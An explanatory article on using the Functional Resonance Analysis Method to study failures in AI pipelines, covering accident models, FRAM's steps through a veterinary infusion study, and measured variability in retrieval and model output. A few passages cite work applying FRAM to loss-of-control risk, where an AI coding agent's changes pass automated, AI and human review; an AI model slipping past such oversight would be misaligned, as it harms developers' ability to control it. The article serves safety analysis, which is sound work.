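# Functional resonance analysis of failures in AI pipelines

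## What is functional resonance analysis, and why apply it to AI?

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is a way to model how the activities in a system depend on one another and how each varies from one occasion to the next. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel devised it to explain accidents in which nothing had broken. Analysts first used it in fields such as aviation, health care and offshore operations, and some now use it on systems built around AI.

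Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines. Its search step retrieves an outdated edition of the relevant dosing guideline, which happens now and then because the archive holds both the old and current editions. The language model words its draft a little more firmly than the guideline does. A nurse with a long queue checks the draft only for tone and obvious slips, as she does with most drafts, and sends it. The patient takes too much of the drug, although the search result, the draft and the nurse's check were each of a kind the clinic accepts every day.

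The assistant is an AI pipeline, a chain of steps that produces a result with AI. The first step in this one is retrieval, in which a search over a store of documents picks out the passages that seem closest to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, computing how likely each possible next piece is and picking one partly at random. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. Many models can also make tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as looking up a record, running code or sending a message. The software returns the result to the model as text. Where mistakes could have serious consequences, a person usually reviews the output and approves, corrects or rejects it.

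Pipelines differ a good deal in their parts and the order of those parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models one in which an AI agent writes changes to a company's software and a developer submits them. Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer then check the changes before they can be added to the company's code.

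### Earlier explanations of accidents

Anyone investigating the overdose would probably begin by looking for the thing that went wrong, a habit with a long history in safety work. Around 1930 Heinrich, who worked from insurance data, compared an accident to a row of five falling dominoes: a person's ancestry and social surroundings, a personal fault, an unsafe act, the accident and the injury (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023). Removing any earlier tile keeps the last one standing, so the investigator works backwards from the injury to find a root cause and remove it. In practice investigators tend to stop at the person closest to the accident, who at the clinic would be the nurse. Bracco and Ivaldi cite an analysis of 27 major aviation accidents in which the reports put the main blame on the pilots or crew in 26.

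James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from 1990, explains more. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and violations by people at the front line. Others are latent conditions that managers and designers created long before. An accident happens when the holes line up. In this model, the clinic's archive, which held two editions of one guideline, was a latent condition that could contribute to an accident on a busy afternoon.

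In a lecture, *Modelling of failures* (2007), Hollnagel argued that both models are flawed because they treat every part of a system like a light bulb, which works until it fails. This is reasonable for equipment, since engineers design machines out of components and can study the components one at a time. But the performance of people and organisations varies around a norm all the time, for better as well as worse, and most of this variation is useful. Hollnagel also distrusted explaining failures as a chain of events. In hindsight the chain seems orderly and even inevitable because only one sequence of events took place, but nobody could have seen that order at the start.

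Bracco and Ivaldi make a similar criticism of the Swiss cheese model. Often, a hole can be recognised only after the accident. The crew of US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines to birds and landed on the Hudson River, although the control tower had suggested returning to LaGuardia. Under the Swiss cheese model, departing from that suggestion counts as a hole, but it saved everyone on board. Bracco and Ivaldi add that two or more factors can each be completely safe alone but dangerous together, as in the clinic example.

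Hollnagel's slides *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (2008) present an analysis of a real near-collision in air traffic control, in which two aircraft came within 1.6 nautical miles and 400 feet of each other. The trouble began with an uncertain plan, formed while one control sector was handing over to another, and grew as the two sectors' goals conflicted and time ran short. The analysis found no root cause. Working methods that controllers had refined over many years were insufficient for that combination of circumstances. The example is imperfect because the analysis also lists breakdowns in coordination, which a follower of Reason would call holes.

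Hollnagel first proposed FRAM in 2004, in *Barriers and accident prevention*, and devoted a book to it in 2012. The name originally stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model, but by 2008 he had changed the last two words to Analysis Method because he no longer wanted it tied to accidents. An analyst lists the activities that make up a piece of work, which FRAM calls functions, describes each under up to six headings, and works in four steps to examine how their variations might combine. The result is a model of the work when it goes well, which the analyst can compare with an occasion when it went badly. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel's 2018 guide, bases FRAM on four principles that amount to a fairly definite view of how accidents happen, so its claim that the method has no built-in theory of accidents is hard to accept in full.

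### The four principles

Hollnagel calls the first principle the equivalence of successes and failures, meaning that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. Most safety work assumes instead that good and bad outcomes have different causes, so a manager can find and fix the causes of the bad ones without disturbing anything else. The nurse's quick reading shows why Hollnagel doubts this. It lets the clinic answer all its patients by evening, but on one afternoon it also let an overdose through. Forbidding it would make the queue grow. Hollnagel does not apply the principle to every failure. In the 2007 lecture he granted that many adverse events do come from a component breaking down, and claimed only that many others do not.

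The equivalence rests on a second principle, that people adjust what they do to the conditions they meet, and that these adjustments are approximate. No procedure can specify work in every detail, and time, information and staff are always limited, so people do something close to what the situation needs, which is usually good enough.

FRAM describes this gap as the difference between work-as-imagined, the work as designers and managers describe it, and work-as-done, the work as people carry it out. The clinic's written procedure may require the nurse to compare every draft with the current guideline, while on a full day she compares only the drafts that look odd to her. Hollnagel does not regard this as misconduct. In a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (2013), he wrote that there would be many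 more accidents if people always stuck rigidly to the rules when something unexpected happened. He gave no figures for this, though the Hudson landing is an example. FRAM is meant chiefly for analysing work-as-done, which makes it demanding to use. An AI pipeline's system diagram and review policy describe work-as-imagined, so learning about work-as-done requires the logs and some time spent beside the reviewers.

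The third principle is that outcomes can be resultant or emergent. The properties of the parts explain a resultant outcome, as a crack explains a leak. Hollnagel defined an emergent outcome as one that cannot be predicted from knowledge of the components or broken down into them. He argued that a single function rarely varies enough to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction, but that several variations can combine to produce a disproportionately large effect. People often expect a grave consequence to have a grave cause, however, and so look for a reckless act. Bracco and Ivaldi call this expectation symmetry bias.

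The definition may be too demanding if read strictly. Someone who notices that the archive holds two editions and that the nurse does not check editions can foresee the overdose at the clinic fairly easily. Most of FRAM's aims require only the weaker claim that nobody can see the danger by inspecting the search, the model and the nurse separately.

Functional resonance, the fourth principle, is Hollnagel's account of how small variations become a large one, using an analogy from physics. A child on a swing moves back and forth at a natural rhythm. Gentle pushes in time with that rhythm build up into a wide arc, while the same pushes at the wrong moments slow the swing down. Bridges have natural rhythms too. Hollnagel's slides show the London Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed severely as people walked across it normally.

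In FRAM, the swing corresponds to one function, and the pushes to the variability of the functions around it. The nurse reads a bit faster on some days than on others. When a fast day coincides with an old guideline and a firmly worded draft, the effects reinforce one another, which FRAM calls amplifying, and what reaches the patient is far outside the usual range. The effects could also have cancelled out, which FRAM calls damping. For example, a nurse who had happened to read the new edition that morning would have caught the error in the dose. Hollnagel defines functional resonance as the noticeable variability that emerges when everyday variations in several functions, each variation too small to notice, interact in a way nobody intended.

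FRAM borrows from physics the idea that the timing and combination of pushes can matter more than the size of any one push. The image should not be taken more literally than that, since nothing in the clinic oscillates and a FRAM analyst measures no frequencies.

Hollnagel thought the combinations were more than bad luck. He reasoned that people behave, and respond to each other's behaviour, with some regularity, so their adjustments coincide in ways that an analyst can look for in advance. He therefore rejected the analogy with stochastic resonance in physics, in which random noise lifts a weak signal above the threshold of detection. If the coincidences had no pattern, FRAM could describe an accident afterwards but would be of little help in preventing one.

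### Why AI pipelines look like a natural subject

FRAM was not designed with variable machines in mind. In his guide to the method, Hollnagel sorts functions into three kinds and gives each a default level of variability. By default, human performance varies often and by a lot, while organisations change slowly, though the differences can be very large. Technology, including information technology, has no significant variability unless the analyst has reason to think otherwise, because engineers design it to be predictable. Hollnagel acknowledges that software can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it works, but the default still leads analysts to focus on people rather than equipment.

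FRAM's assumption that technology is stable is sensible for a payroll program, which gives the same output for the same input. The technical parts of an AI pipeline can vary more. Sampling alone can change an answer when nothing else has changed. A search may return different passages because a user phrased the question differently or because someone added documents to the store overnight, and these differences carry into the text from which the model writes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI, says that AI differs from other complex engineered systems partly because its capabilities can be probabilistic and spread over several components. Carlucci and colleagues had to override FRAM's assumption before they could model their coding agent, and they suggested a formal extension of the method for functions that are neither human nor technological in the traditional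 sense.

Such an extension would have to address FRAM's second principle, which is about people and organisations adjusting to shortages of time and information. A language model's output depends heavily on the text it receives, and one could stretch the word "adjustment" to cover that. But the random part of sampling is more like the noise in stochastic resonance, the version of resonance that Hollnagel rejected, than like a nurse saving time. So the method fits AI pipelines well because their parts vary and depend on each other, although some of the variation does not arise in the way the theory supposes.

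The main reason to try FRAM anyway is that the alternatives leave out parts of the problem. Developers of advanced AI mostly seek assurance by testing the model. Carlucci and colleagues wanted to assess the arrangement around it, including the reviewers, the monitoring and the company's policies. They did not use fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of component failures, because such methods assume that some part has failed and that an identifiable event started the accident. There may be no such event when people lose control of an AI system gradually. With FRAM, they could ask whether ordinary variation could cause harm even while every safeguard worked as designed.

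FRAM is not the right tool for every AI failure. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) compared seven methods and judged only two, including FRAM, suitable for systems whose parts depend tightly on each other and which nobody can fully describe. They also concluded that no method is best for all conditions. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which had commissioned the study, concluded from it that simpler methods would be enough for most of the incidents its industry investigates. It listed questions to ask before choosing a method, including whether the event was new, whether it involved several subsystems, and whether its consequences were out of proportion to its cause. A pipeline that stops because a password has expired doesn't need a FRAM analysis. The clinic's overdose is a much better candidate because it involved the archive, the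 model and the nurse, and began with only an old document.

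## How is a FRAM analysis carried out?

In a FRAM analysis, the analyst first decides the scope, then identifies the functions, describes how each one varies, works out how the variations could combine, and decides what to monitor or change. Hollnagel counts the last four as the steps of the method. Some analysts call the scope decision step 0, as in *Exploring interdependencies, vulnerabilities, gaps and bridges in care transitions* (Hedqvist, Praetorius and Ekstedt, 2023).

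McMillan (2026), in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, carried out a FRAM analysis at a referral hospital for small animals in the United Kingdom. He studied how staff give medicines by infusion, that is, gradually into a vein, often with a pump. The hospital had written procedures, online dose calculators, a printed sheet for each patient's infusions, a rule that a second person checks the dose, and pumps programmed with safe limits. Staff still reported medication errors.

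### Setting the scope

The analyst first states whether the analysis concerns a past event or a possible future one. In his report for the Swedish regulator, Hollnagel pointed out that an investigator knows the working conditions of a past event but must estimate those of a future one. McMillan wanted to redesign the process, so he looked at everyday infusions rather than one particular error.

The boundary of the analysis is harder to settle, because an activity has no physical edge. Hollnagel found planning duties in several parts of the organisation at a Swedish nuclear plant, so an analysis confined to the planning group would have missed some of them. Hedqvist and colleagues modelled how older patients leave hospital and ended their analysis 72 hours after the patient got home. An analyst can later move the boundary if something outside it turns out to matter.

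Setting the scope also means choosing a level of detail. Hollnagel's rough rule is to describe the work at the level where a variation would affect the result. An analysis of an infusion would therefore include how a nurse works out the dose, but probably not how she picks up the syringe.

### Identifying and describing the functions

In *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM*, Hollnagel (2018) advises writing down the main functions, perhaps four to six, before describing any of them in detail. He calls this breadth before depth; root cause analysis goes into depth first. Each function's name starts with a verb, as in "calculate the dose".

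Most of the knowledge has to come from the people who do the work. Hollnagel suggests asking them about ordinary days: how they know they can begin, what they do when equipment is missing, and how often they change their way of working. McMillan put questions like these into an anonymous online survey, which 45 of roughly 100 staff completed, and took work-as-imagined from the hospital's written procedures. A survey is an easy way to learn about work-as-done, but it gives rather little detail, because he could not ask follow-up questions. Hedqvist and colleagues held 45 interviews and spent 86 hours watching people at work.

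The hospital's procedures described seven tasks. McMillan's model has 43 functions (his abstract gives 45), and he found that the phases overlapped instead of following one another. He took this contrast as evidence that the procedures oversimplify the work. The count alone is weak evidence, since a FRAM analysis would split almost any seven-task procedure into many more functions. He had stronger evidence from the staff, who told him that they often could not use the dose calculator, print the infusion sheet or double-check the dose as the procedures required, especially during anaesthesia, in emergencies and out of hours.

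Once the functions are on paper, the analyst describes each of them by up to six aspects. The examples below are McMillan's.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example from the infusion study |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function transforms, or what starts it | A decision to treat, which becomes a medication order |
| Output | What the function produces | A syringe or bag containing the intended dilution |
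| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | An accurate body weight for calculating the dose |
| Resource | What the function needs or consumes while it runs | A pump to deliver the medicine |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | A double-check of the dose calculation |
| Time | When, how fast or in what order the function must run | Urgency, which limits how long a step can take |

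Beginners often confuse inputs with preconditions. An input starts the function, whereas a precondition only has to hold before the function begins. For example, a medication order is an input because it prompts the nurse to prepare a syringe. The animal's weight is a precondition because it must be on record first, but recording it does not prompt the nurse to act. Hollnagel does not consider confusing the two critical, as long as the item appears somewhere in the model.

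Resources and controls are also easy to mix up. A resource is something the work uses, while a control steers the work towards the right result. The dose calculator could be either, because Hollnagel lists software among the resources and programs among the controls. McMillan treats using the calculator as a control, since its purpose is to keep the dose correct. The computer it runs on is a resource, and staff had trouble finding a free one. It can help to ask whether the work would stop without the item or carry on unguided.

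Hollnagel divides resources into those that the function uses up, such as a drug, and those that only have to be present, such as a nurse's competence. He calls the second kind execution conditions. They differ from preconditions because they have to last for as long as the function runs. Time could count as a resource, a control or a precondition, but he gives it its own aspect because it affects work in so many ways.

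Few functions need all six aspects, so the team describes only the ones it considers relevant. The FRAM website's *How to Build a FRAM Model* suggests letting any member veto a proposed aspect, to keep the team from adding too much detail. A function under study needs at least an input and an output, but if the team describes only those two aspects, the model becomes an ordinary flow chart.

Every aspect must also connect to another function. If calculating a dose requires a body weight, some function, such as "weigh the animal", has to produce that weight. If infusing the drug requires a pump, another function has to supply it. This rule exposes work that people take for granted, but it could also make a model grow without end.

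### Foreground, background and instantiations

Background functions stop the FRAM model from growing further. The analyst treats them as stable during the work and does not examine what they depend on. In an analysis of infusions, for example, training could be a background function that supplies the nurses' competence. Foreground functions are those whose variability the analyst studies.

Hollnagel assumes that background functions, such as a nurse's competence or a written instruction, are stable, meaning only that they do not change while the work is going on. A stable instruction may still be wrong. If the analyst suspects that a background function varies in a way that matters, the analyst moves it to the foreground and describes it more fully. The FRAM website's *A FRAM Glossary* puts the stopping point where no unexplained variability remains, an ideal that few analysts could reach.

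In a FRAM diagram, each function is a hexagon with a corner for each aspect. A line from the output corner of one hexagon to a non-output corner of another marks a coupling. The position of a hexagon on the page has no meaning, so a function on the left need not come first. In the Swedish report, Hollnagel insisted that the table of descriptions is the model and the diagram is only a picture of it. After drawing a diagram, McMillan called it "extremely complex, messy and difficult to follow" and thought the tables might be a better basis for redesigning the work.

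A model contains every coupling that could be active, and an instantiation is the subset that is active on one occasion or under one set of conditions. On a quiet ward, a vet might write the order, a nurse might use the calculator and print the sheet, and a colleague might check the syringe against it. In an emergency at night, the vet might call out the order and the nurse might do the sum in her head, with no sheet to check the syringe against. The same model covers both occasions, but fewer of its couplings are active in the emergency.

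Only an instantiation puts the functions in order, so an analyst needs one to say for certain which functions are upstream and which are downstream. An accident investigation needs an instantiation of the event, while a risk assessment needs several to cover different conditions. McMillan described how practice differed between clinical areas but did not work through a particular infusion, so his results concern the process in general.

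Published diagrams can be confusing because the glossary reserves connecting lines for instantiations, while Hollnagel's 2018 guide also uses them in models to show possible couplings.

### Describing how the functions vary

The analyst next describes how the output of each foreground function varies. Hollnagel concentrates on outputs because variation that never shows up in the output does not affect anything else. In the simplest version, the analyst records only the output's timing and precision.

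An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all. Hollnagel treats "not at all" as an extreme case of "too late", since an output may arrive when it is no longer useful. McMillan's respondents reported that they started some infusions at once and others after a delay, and wrote up the record before, during or after giving the drug. Some double-checks never took place.

In terms of precision, an output is precise if it meets the needs of the function that uses it, acceptable if it requires some adjustment, and imprecise if it is incomplete, wrong, ambiguous or misleading. The rating therefore depends on the recipient. A nurse who has worked with the same vet for years may know exactly what "the usual rate" means, while a temporary nurse may have no idea. The hospital employed many temporary staff, and McMillan found that its orders ranged from exact to vague, partly because the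 people giving them assumed others would understand.

Timing and precision do not cover every problem. If a nurse gives a correct dose on time to the wrong animal, neither describes the problem very well. Hollnagel offers a longer list for such cases, which includes the wrong object or recipient, the wrong sequence and the wrong duration. He recommends starting with timing and precision and adding others only where the analysis needs them.

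The analyst also considers why an output varies. The source may be internal, in whoever or whatever performs the function, or external, in the surroundings. The table below lists internal and external sources for each of Hollnagel's three kinds of function, along with its default variability. He adopted these categories for practical reasons and does not claim that they reflect any deep theory.

| Type of function | Expected variability | Internal sources | External sources | Example at the hospital |
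|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | None to speak of in the conditions its designers intended | Wear; inner workings that nobody fully understands | Poor maintenance, overloading, misuse | A pump delivers the drug at a set rate |
| Human | Frequent and large | Fatigue, stress, personality, biases in judgement | Colleagues' expectations, the employer's demands | A nurse calculates a dose |
| Organisational | Infrequent but large | Quality of communication, culture, lines of authority | Regulation, commercial pressure, supplies | The hospital decides which drugs to stock in each area |

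Hollnagel assumes that human and organisational functions will vary in practice unless working conditions are ideal. The analyst first records how a function could vary in general, which FRAM calls its potential variability. Its actual variability is how the analyst can reasonably expect the function to vary in one instantiation.

McMillan's respondents attributed variation mostly to external causes, such as urgency, interruptions, workload and poor access to computers. We might expect people to explain their own shortcuts this way, and McMillan acknowledged that some may have adjusted their answers to suit the organisation. But much of what they said is believable, because staff in different areas described different pressures. They favoured speed in emergencies and anaesthesia, and thoroughness on the wards and in intensive care.

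Hollnagel once offered a more mechanical way to estimate variability. In the Swedish report, he listed eleven common conditions, including training, time pressure and the quality of communication, and rated each as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable. A single poor rating raised a function's expected variability. When two reactor units at the nuclear plant came under a common organisation, he judged four conditions inadequate for planning. Two of them, training and available time, implied high variability. He presented the ratings as an illustration, open to discussion. His 2018 guide omits the list, and the glossary recommends representing such influences as background functions. This seems better because the analyst must say where the time pressure or poor training comes from.

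Couplings are the remaining source of variability, and Hollnagel considers them the main one. For example, a well-rested nurse working in a quiet room will still produce uncertain results if the order is vague.

### Working out how the variations combine

A precise output does not increase the variability of the next function and may reduce it. An acceptable output may increase it a little, since somebody has to adjust. An imprecise output forces the next person to interpret or check it, which takes time from other work. One kind of variation can therefore turn into another. For example, a nurse who phones the vet about a vague order gets the dose right but starts the infusion late.

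The effect also depends on which aspect the output serves. In Hollnagel's nuclear example, a late plan can delay the start of a job if the plan is the job's input or precondition, and a wrong plan can lead people to do the job incorrectly if the plan is a control. The table below applies the same reasoning to infusions. Its entries follow from the definitions of the aspects and are not results from McMillan's study.

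| The output serves as | Too early | Too late or not at all | Imprecise | On time and precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (medication order) | Amplified: preparation starts before the vet has settled the treatment | Amplified: preparation starts late or never | Amplified: the nurse guesses, or stops to ask | Damped: the nurse knows what to prepare |
| Precondition (body weight) | Little effect, unless the weight has since changed | Amplified: staff wait, or estimate the weight | Amplified: a correct calculation gives a wrong dose | Damped: nobody has to estimate |
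| Resource (pump) | Damped: nobody has to search for one | Amplified: staff wait or improvise | Amplified: an unsuitable pump calls for a workaround | Damped: staff can use the standard method |
| Control (double-check) | Amplified: later changes escape the check | Amplified: the infusion runs unchecked | Amplified: a superficial check gives false reassurance | Damped: the checker catches errors before they reach the animal |
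| Time (deadline for the next syringe) | Little effect, unless the infusion rate changes | Amplified: staff hurry, or the infusion runs out | Amplified: each person picks a different moment | Damped: the new syringe is ready when the old one ends |

A table like this covers one coupling at a time, while functional resonance involves several. Suppose a vet asks for a drug "at the usual rate" during an emergency. The nurse can't find a free computer, so she works out the dose in her head, assuming the dilution used on her own ward. A busy colleague listens to her reasoning, finds it plausible and agrees. McMillan does not report this case, but his respondents described each kind of shortcut in it. Such shortcuts usually get an animal treated quickly.

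The danger comes mainly from one vague output, the order, which affects two functions. The nurse bases her calculation on it, and her colleague needs it to check the result. A double-check normally damps arithmetic mistakes, but here the colleague has nothing exact to compare the answer with, so the check fails when the calculation is least reliable.

Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. In one of his examples, the function "check identity of patient" has five upstream couplings and three downstream. Having many couplings is only a hint, and the analyst still has to examine what passes along each one. Although some analysts score variability, the method remains mostly qualitative because, according to Hollnagel, there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.

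### Deciding what to monitor or change

Hollnagel recommends removing a hazard altogether if a change can do so. Otherwise, he prefers to damp the variability without trying to eliminate it. *A Brief Introduction to the FRAM*, on the FRAM website, points out that analysts can also strengthen helpful variation. They have little other guidance on this last step, which the 2018 guide omits as beyond the basics of the method.

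McMillan mainly recommended rewriting the procedures to allow for emergencies and anaesthesia, where staff have good reason to be quick. He also proposed single-sheet dose calculators for those areas and a double-check with clearly defined parts, supported by an automatic check in the calculator. The pumps would get separate drug settings for the wards, intensive care and anaesthesia. The calculator would show when an infusion would run out, so that staff could prepare enough to last the night.

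Most of these proposals would reduce the need to remember or improvise, and they follow fairly directly from what the staff reported. The proposal for a prescribing template with mandatory fields, including the reasons for the treatment, is less convincing. Staff already skip paperwork when an animal is in danger, and they might well skip a longer form too. Before the hospital adopts the template, an analyst can add it to the FRAM model as a new control and examine what happens when it arrives late or half complete. McMillan has not tested whether any of his proposals improves safety.

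The last step covers monitoring as well as change. Hollnagel's (2017) slides for new users, *FRAM*, list indicators alongside barriers and redesign. A useful indicator would show variability growing before it harms anyone. For example, the hospital could count the infusions its staff prepare without the calculator. McMillan suggested visible signs of low stock, prompts to reassess each infusion, and a one-click form for reporting problems.

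### What the software checks

The FRAM Model Visualiser is a free program for writing the descriptions and drawing the hexagons. Hollnagel and Hill (2020), in *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)*, explain that it draws a line wherever the output of one function has the same name as another function's aspect. If a name has no match, the program marks the aspect as an orphan with a red ring. The program compares only the text, so a spelling mistake can make a valid aspect an orphan, and two aspects left blank by accident can be connected.

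The program also automatically treats a function as background, and shades it grey, if it has only inputs or only outputs. It treats all other functions as foreground. A function is therefore shaded grey because the analyst has entered little about it, and the shading is not evidence that the function is stable.

The paid version can colour each function by the timing and precision the analyst has chosen, and it passes the greatest upstream variability on to the functions downstream. This helps show where problems could spread, but the software does not calculate whether a careful double-check along the way would damp them.

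A second tool, the FRAM Model Interpreter, is now part of the Visualiser and tests whether the activity can run from beginning to end. It works in cycles. By default, a function becomes active once all its inputs and other aspects are present, and its output is available to other functions in the next cycle. The run ends when every final function has been active, or when a cycle activates nothing new. Before it starts, the Interpreter warns about orphans and missing inputs and outputs.

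Feedback often stops a run. At the hospital, a vet may change an order after seeing how the animal responds. If the analyst makes that response a required input to ordering, the order waits for the response, the response waits for the infusion, and the infusion waits for the order. The analyst can fix this by letting ordering begin when any one of its inputs is present. The analyst can also set controls and the other aspects to "None", which makes the Interpreter ignore them. Setting the double-check to "None" would represent a night when nobody had time to do one.

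A completed run shows that the descriptions fit together and that the activity can finish under the chosen settings, but not that the hospital works that way. In *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021) checked their model's accuracy and consistency separately. Seven human factors specialists reviewed and corrected the model of drivers overtaking over several meetings before the researchers used the Interpreter to check it for consistency. Newer versions of the software can also calculate with numbers attached to the functions, but according to Cambrensis (2024), users define the calculations.

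So the analyst still has to judge what the functions are, how much they vary and which variations would reinforce each other. McMillan spent about 40 hours on this after collecting his data. He found variations and workarounds easy to spot but had more trouble working out how the functions affect one another, and he has not validated the model. The FRAM website's *Strengths & Weaknesses* attributes such difficulty to the newness of the method. That may partly explain McMillan's trouble, since he had no formal training and taught himself from guides and published examples. But in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and de Vos (2022) found gaps in the guidance itself, which they thought could lead to misuse and disappointing results. McMillan concluded that following online instructions is not enough.

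## How much do the parts of an AI pipeline vary when nothing is broken?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the technical parts of an AI pipeline vary enough to count as foreground functions in a FRAM model, although the default in FRAM is to treat technology as stable. How much they vary depends heavily on what else has changed. A search can return the same passages every time until someone adds documents to the store. An agent, a model that works through a task in several steps and chooses its own tool calls, can solve a task once and fail on the next attempt with identical instructions.

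The table below describes how the parts vary in timing and precision. This variation follows from how each part works and does not require a fault.

| Part | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A new document may wait hours or days before the search can find it | The passages may be near misses, or come from the wrong edition |
| Model | Long answers and busy servers take more time | Wording, emphasis and sometimes content differ between runs |
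| Tools | A reply may come late or not at all | A reply may be correct in form but out of date |
| Agent | The number of steps differs, and with it the time and cost | The agent may take another route, or succeed only sometimes |
| Human reviewer | A long queue delays the review or shortens it | One reviewer approves what another would correct |

### Retrieval

Before a search can compare a question with passages of text, an embedding model turns each into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the search looks for the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. Checking every passage takes too long in a large store, so most systems use an index that narrows the search, for example by grouping the vectors into clusters and looking only in the few clusters nearest to the question. This approximate search can miss a passage that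 an exact search would find.

Engineers measure the misses by recall, the share of the true nearest items that the search returns. They usually tune an index until its average recall reaches a target, which can hide poor results on individual queries. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three common types of index to an average recall of 0.99 and searched each for the 100 items nearest to each query. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries fell below 0.99, meaning that the search missed at least two of the 100. When queries were unlike the stored data, such as real users' questions, and there were no past queries to tune on, the share was between 51% and 99.6%. The share also grew as the data changed, rising for one index from 13.5% to 22.3% after five rounds of inserting and deleting a tenth of the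 data.

Missing two items in a hundred could matter in the clinic's archive, where the current edition of the guideline may be the only passage with the right dose. Loh and Lee accept that a few misses do little harm when a model writes from the results, but their reason is that the passages are largely interchangeable. They also cite an index that found none of the ten nearest items for 4.8% of queries, even though its average recall was 0.9. Their own search method limits the chance of a poor result on each query separately. It missed its target 45 times in about 4.2 million trials, but a single query took about 2.5 times as long as with a popular index tuned in the usual way.

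Approximate search can still be repeatable, however. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built several types of index five times each from the same vectors, with the random choices fixed in advance. Every type returned identical results in all five runs, even when they spread the search over four machines. The clinic's archive would probably return the same passages if a patient asked the same question twice in a row.

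Search results change when the store changes. Wang and Tallent started with about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and repeated 100 queries. On average, 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in the same order. For one index, the figure ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged store, so even an exact search would have replaced about a fifth of the results if the new documents resembled the old. Most of this variation is therefore what a properly working search would produce.

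A change of embedding model has a much larger effect. When Wang and Tallent ran exact searches with three such models, the top 50 documents from any two overlapped by only 43% to 54%. Rebuilding an index can also change the results, because some types are built using random choices. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes one popular type, in which each upper level holds a random sample of the items in the level below. Wang and Tallent fixed such choices in advance, so their identical results do not show how much an ordinary rebuild would change. All these experiments tested only the search, without using a model to generate answers from the passages, so they do not show how many answers would have changed.

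Competing versions of a document do affect answers. Two editions share most of their wording, so their vectors are close together and the search has little basis for preferring the right one. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) wrote 100 questions about 34 software documents, many of them releases of the same manual. Twenty of the questions were about the content of a particular version. With ordinary retrieval, the strongest of three language models answered 55% of these correctly. With the researchers' own system, which records the version of each passage and filters by it, the same model answered all 20 correctly.

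The test had only twenty questions, and the researchers designed it to show the problem, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The questions named the version, which helped the filter. Patients asking the clinic about a dose won't mention an edition of the guideline, so the clinic would have to tell its system which edition is current.

Sources can disagree even when all of them are current. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted recommendations from guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease into 124 groups, only 44 of which were consistent. A search can return one side of such a disagreement without malfunctioning.

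The order of the passages can also change the answer, though researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) moved one relevant passage through five positions among mostly harmless irrelevant ones, and accuracy changed by up to 5 percentage points. They then tested several deliberate orderings of the passages that real searches returned for 1,500 questions, and none differed significantly from a random ordering. Real searches tend to rank misleading passages near the top along with useful ones, so an ordering that favours the useful passages also favours the misleading ones.

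*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to individual questions. It gave small language models the same five passages, including the one with the right answer, in different orders. The answers varied substantially, even when the right passage came first. This is compatible with the earlier result, because average accuracy stays about the same if a new order turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. A patient gets only one answer, so for a FRAM analysis the individual changes matter more than the average.

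Zhang and colleagues also reduced the problem by training the models. They ran each model on all 120 possible orders, then trained it to prefer the correct answers it gave in some orders to the wrong ones it gave in others. The average share of correct answers across three sets of questions rose from 46% to 52% for one model and from 48% to 50% for another.

### The model

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. If piece *i* has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

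p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible pieces. Suppose only two pieces are in contention, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, practically always. At a setting of exactly zero the software skips the random draw and takes the highest score.

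Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding and to other people's requests.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A language model scores the possible next pieces of text using enormous numbers of additions. For speed, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the most efficient order of additions depends on the batch's size. The scores for one user's question therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two pieces of text are almost tied, this shift can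 decide which one ranks first, and the model then continues its answer from a different piece.

Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that the variation in answers was not caused by chips doing many calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A server also gives identical answers if it receives an identical set of requests, but users can't control what others send, so the same request can get different answers.

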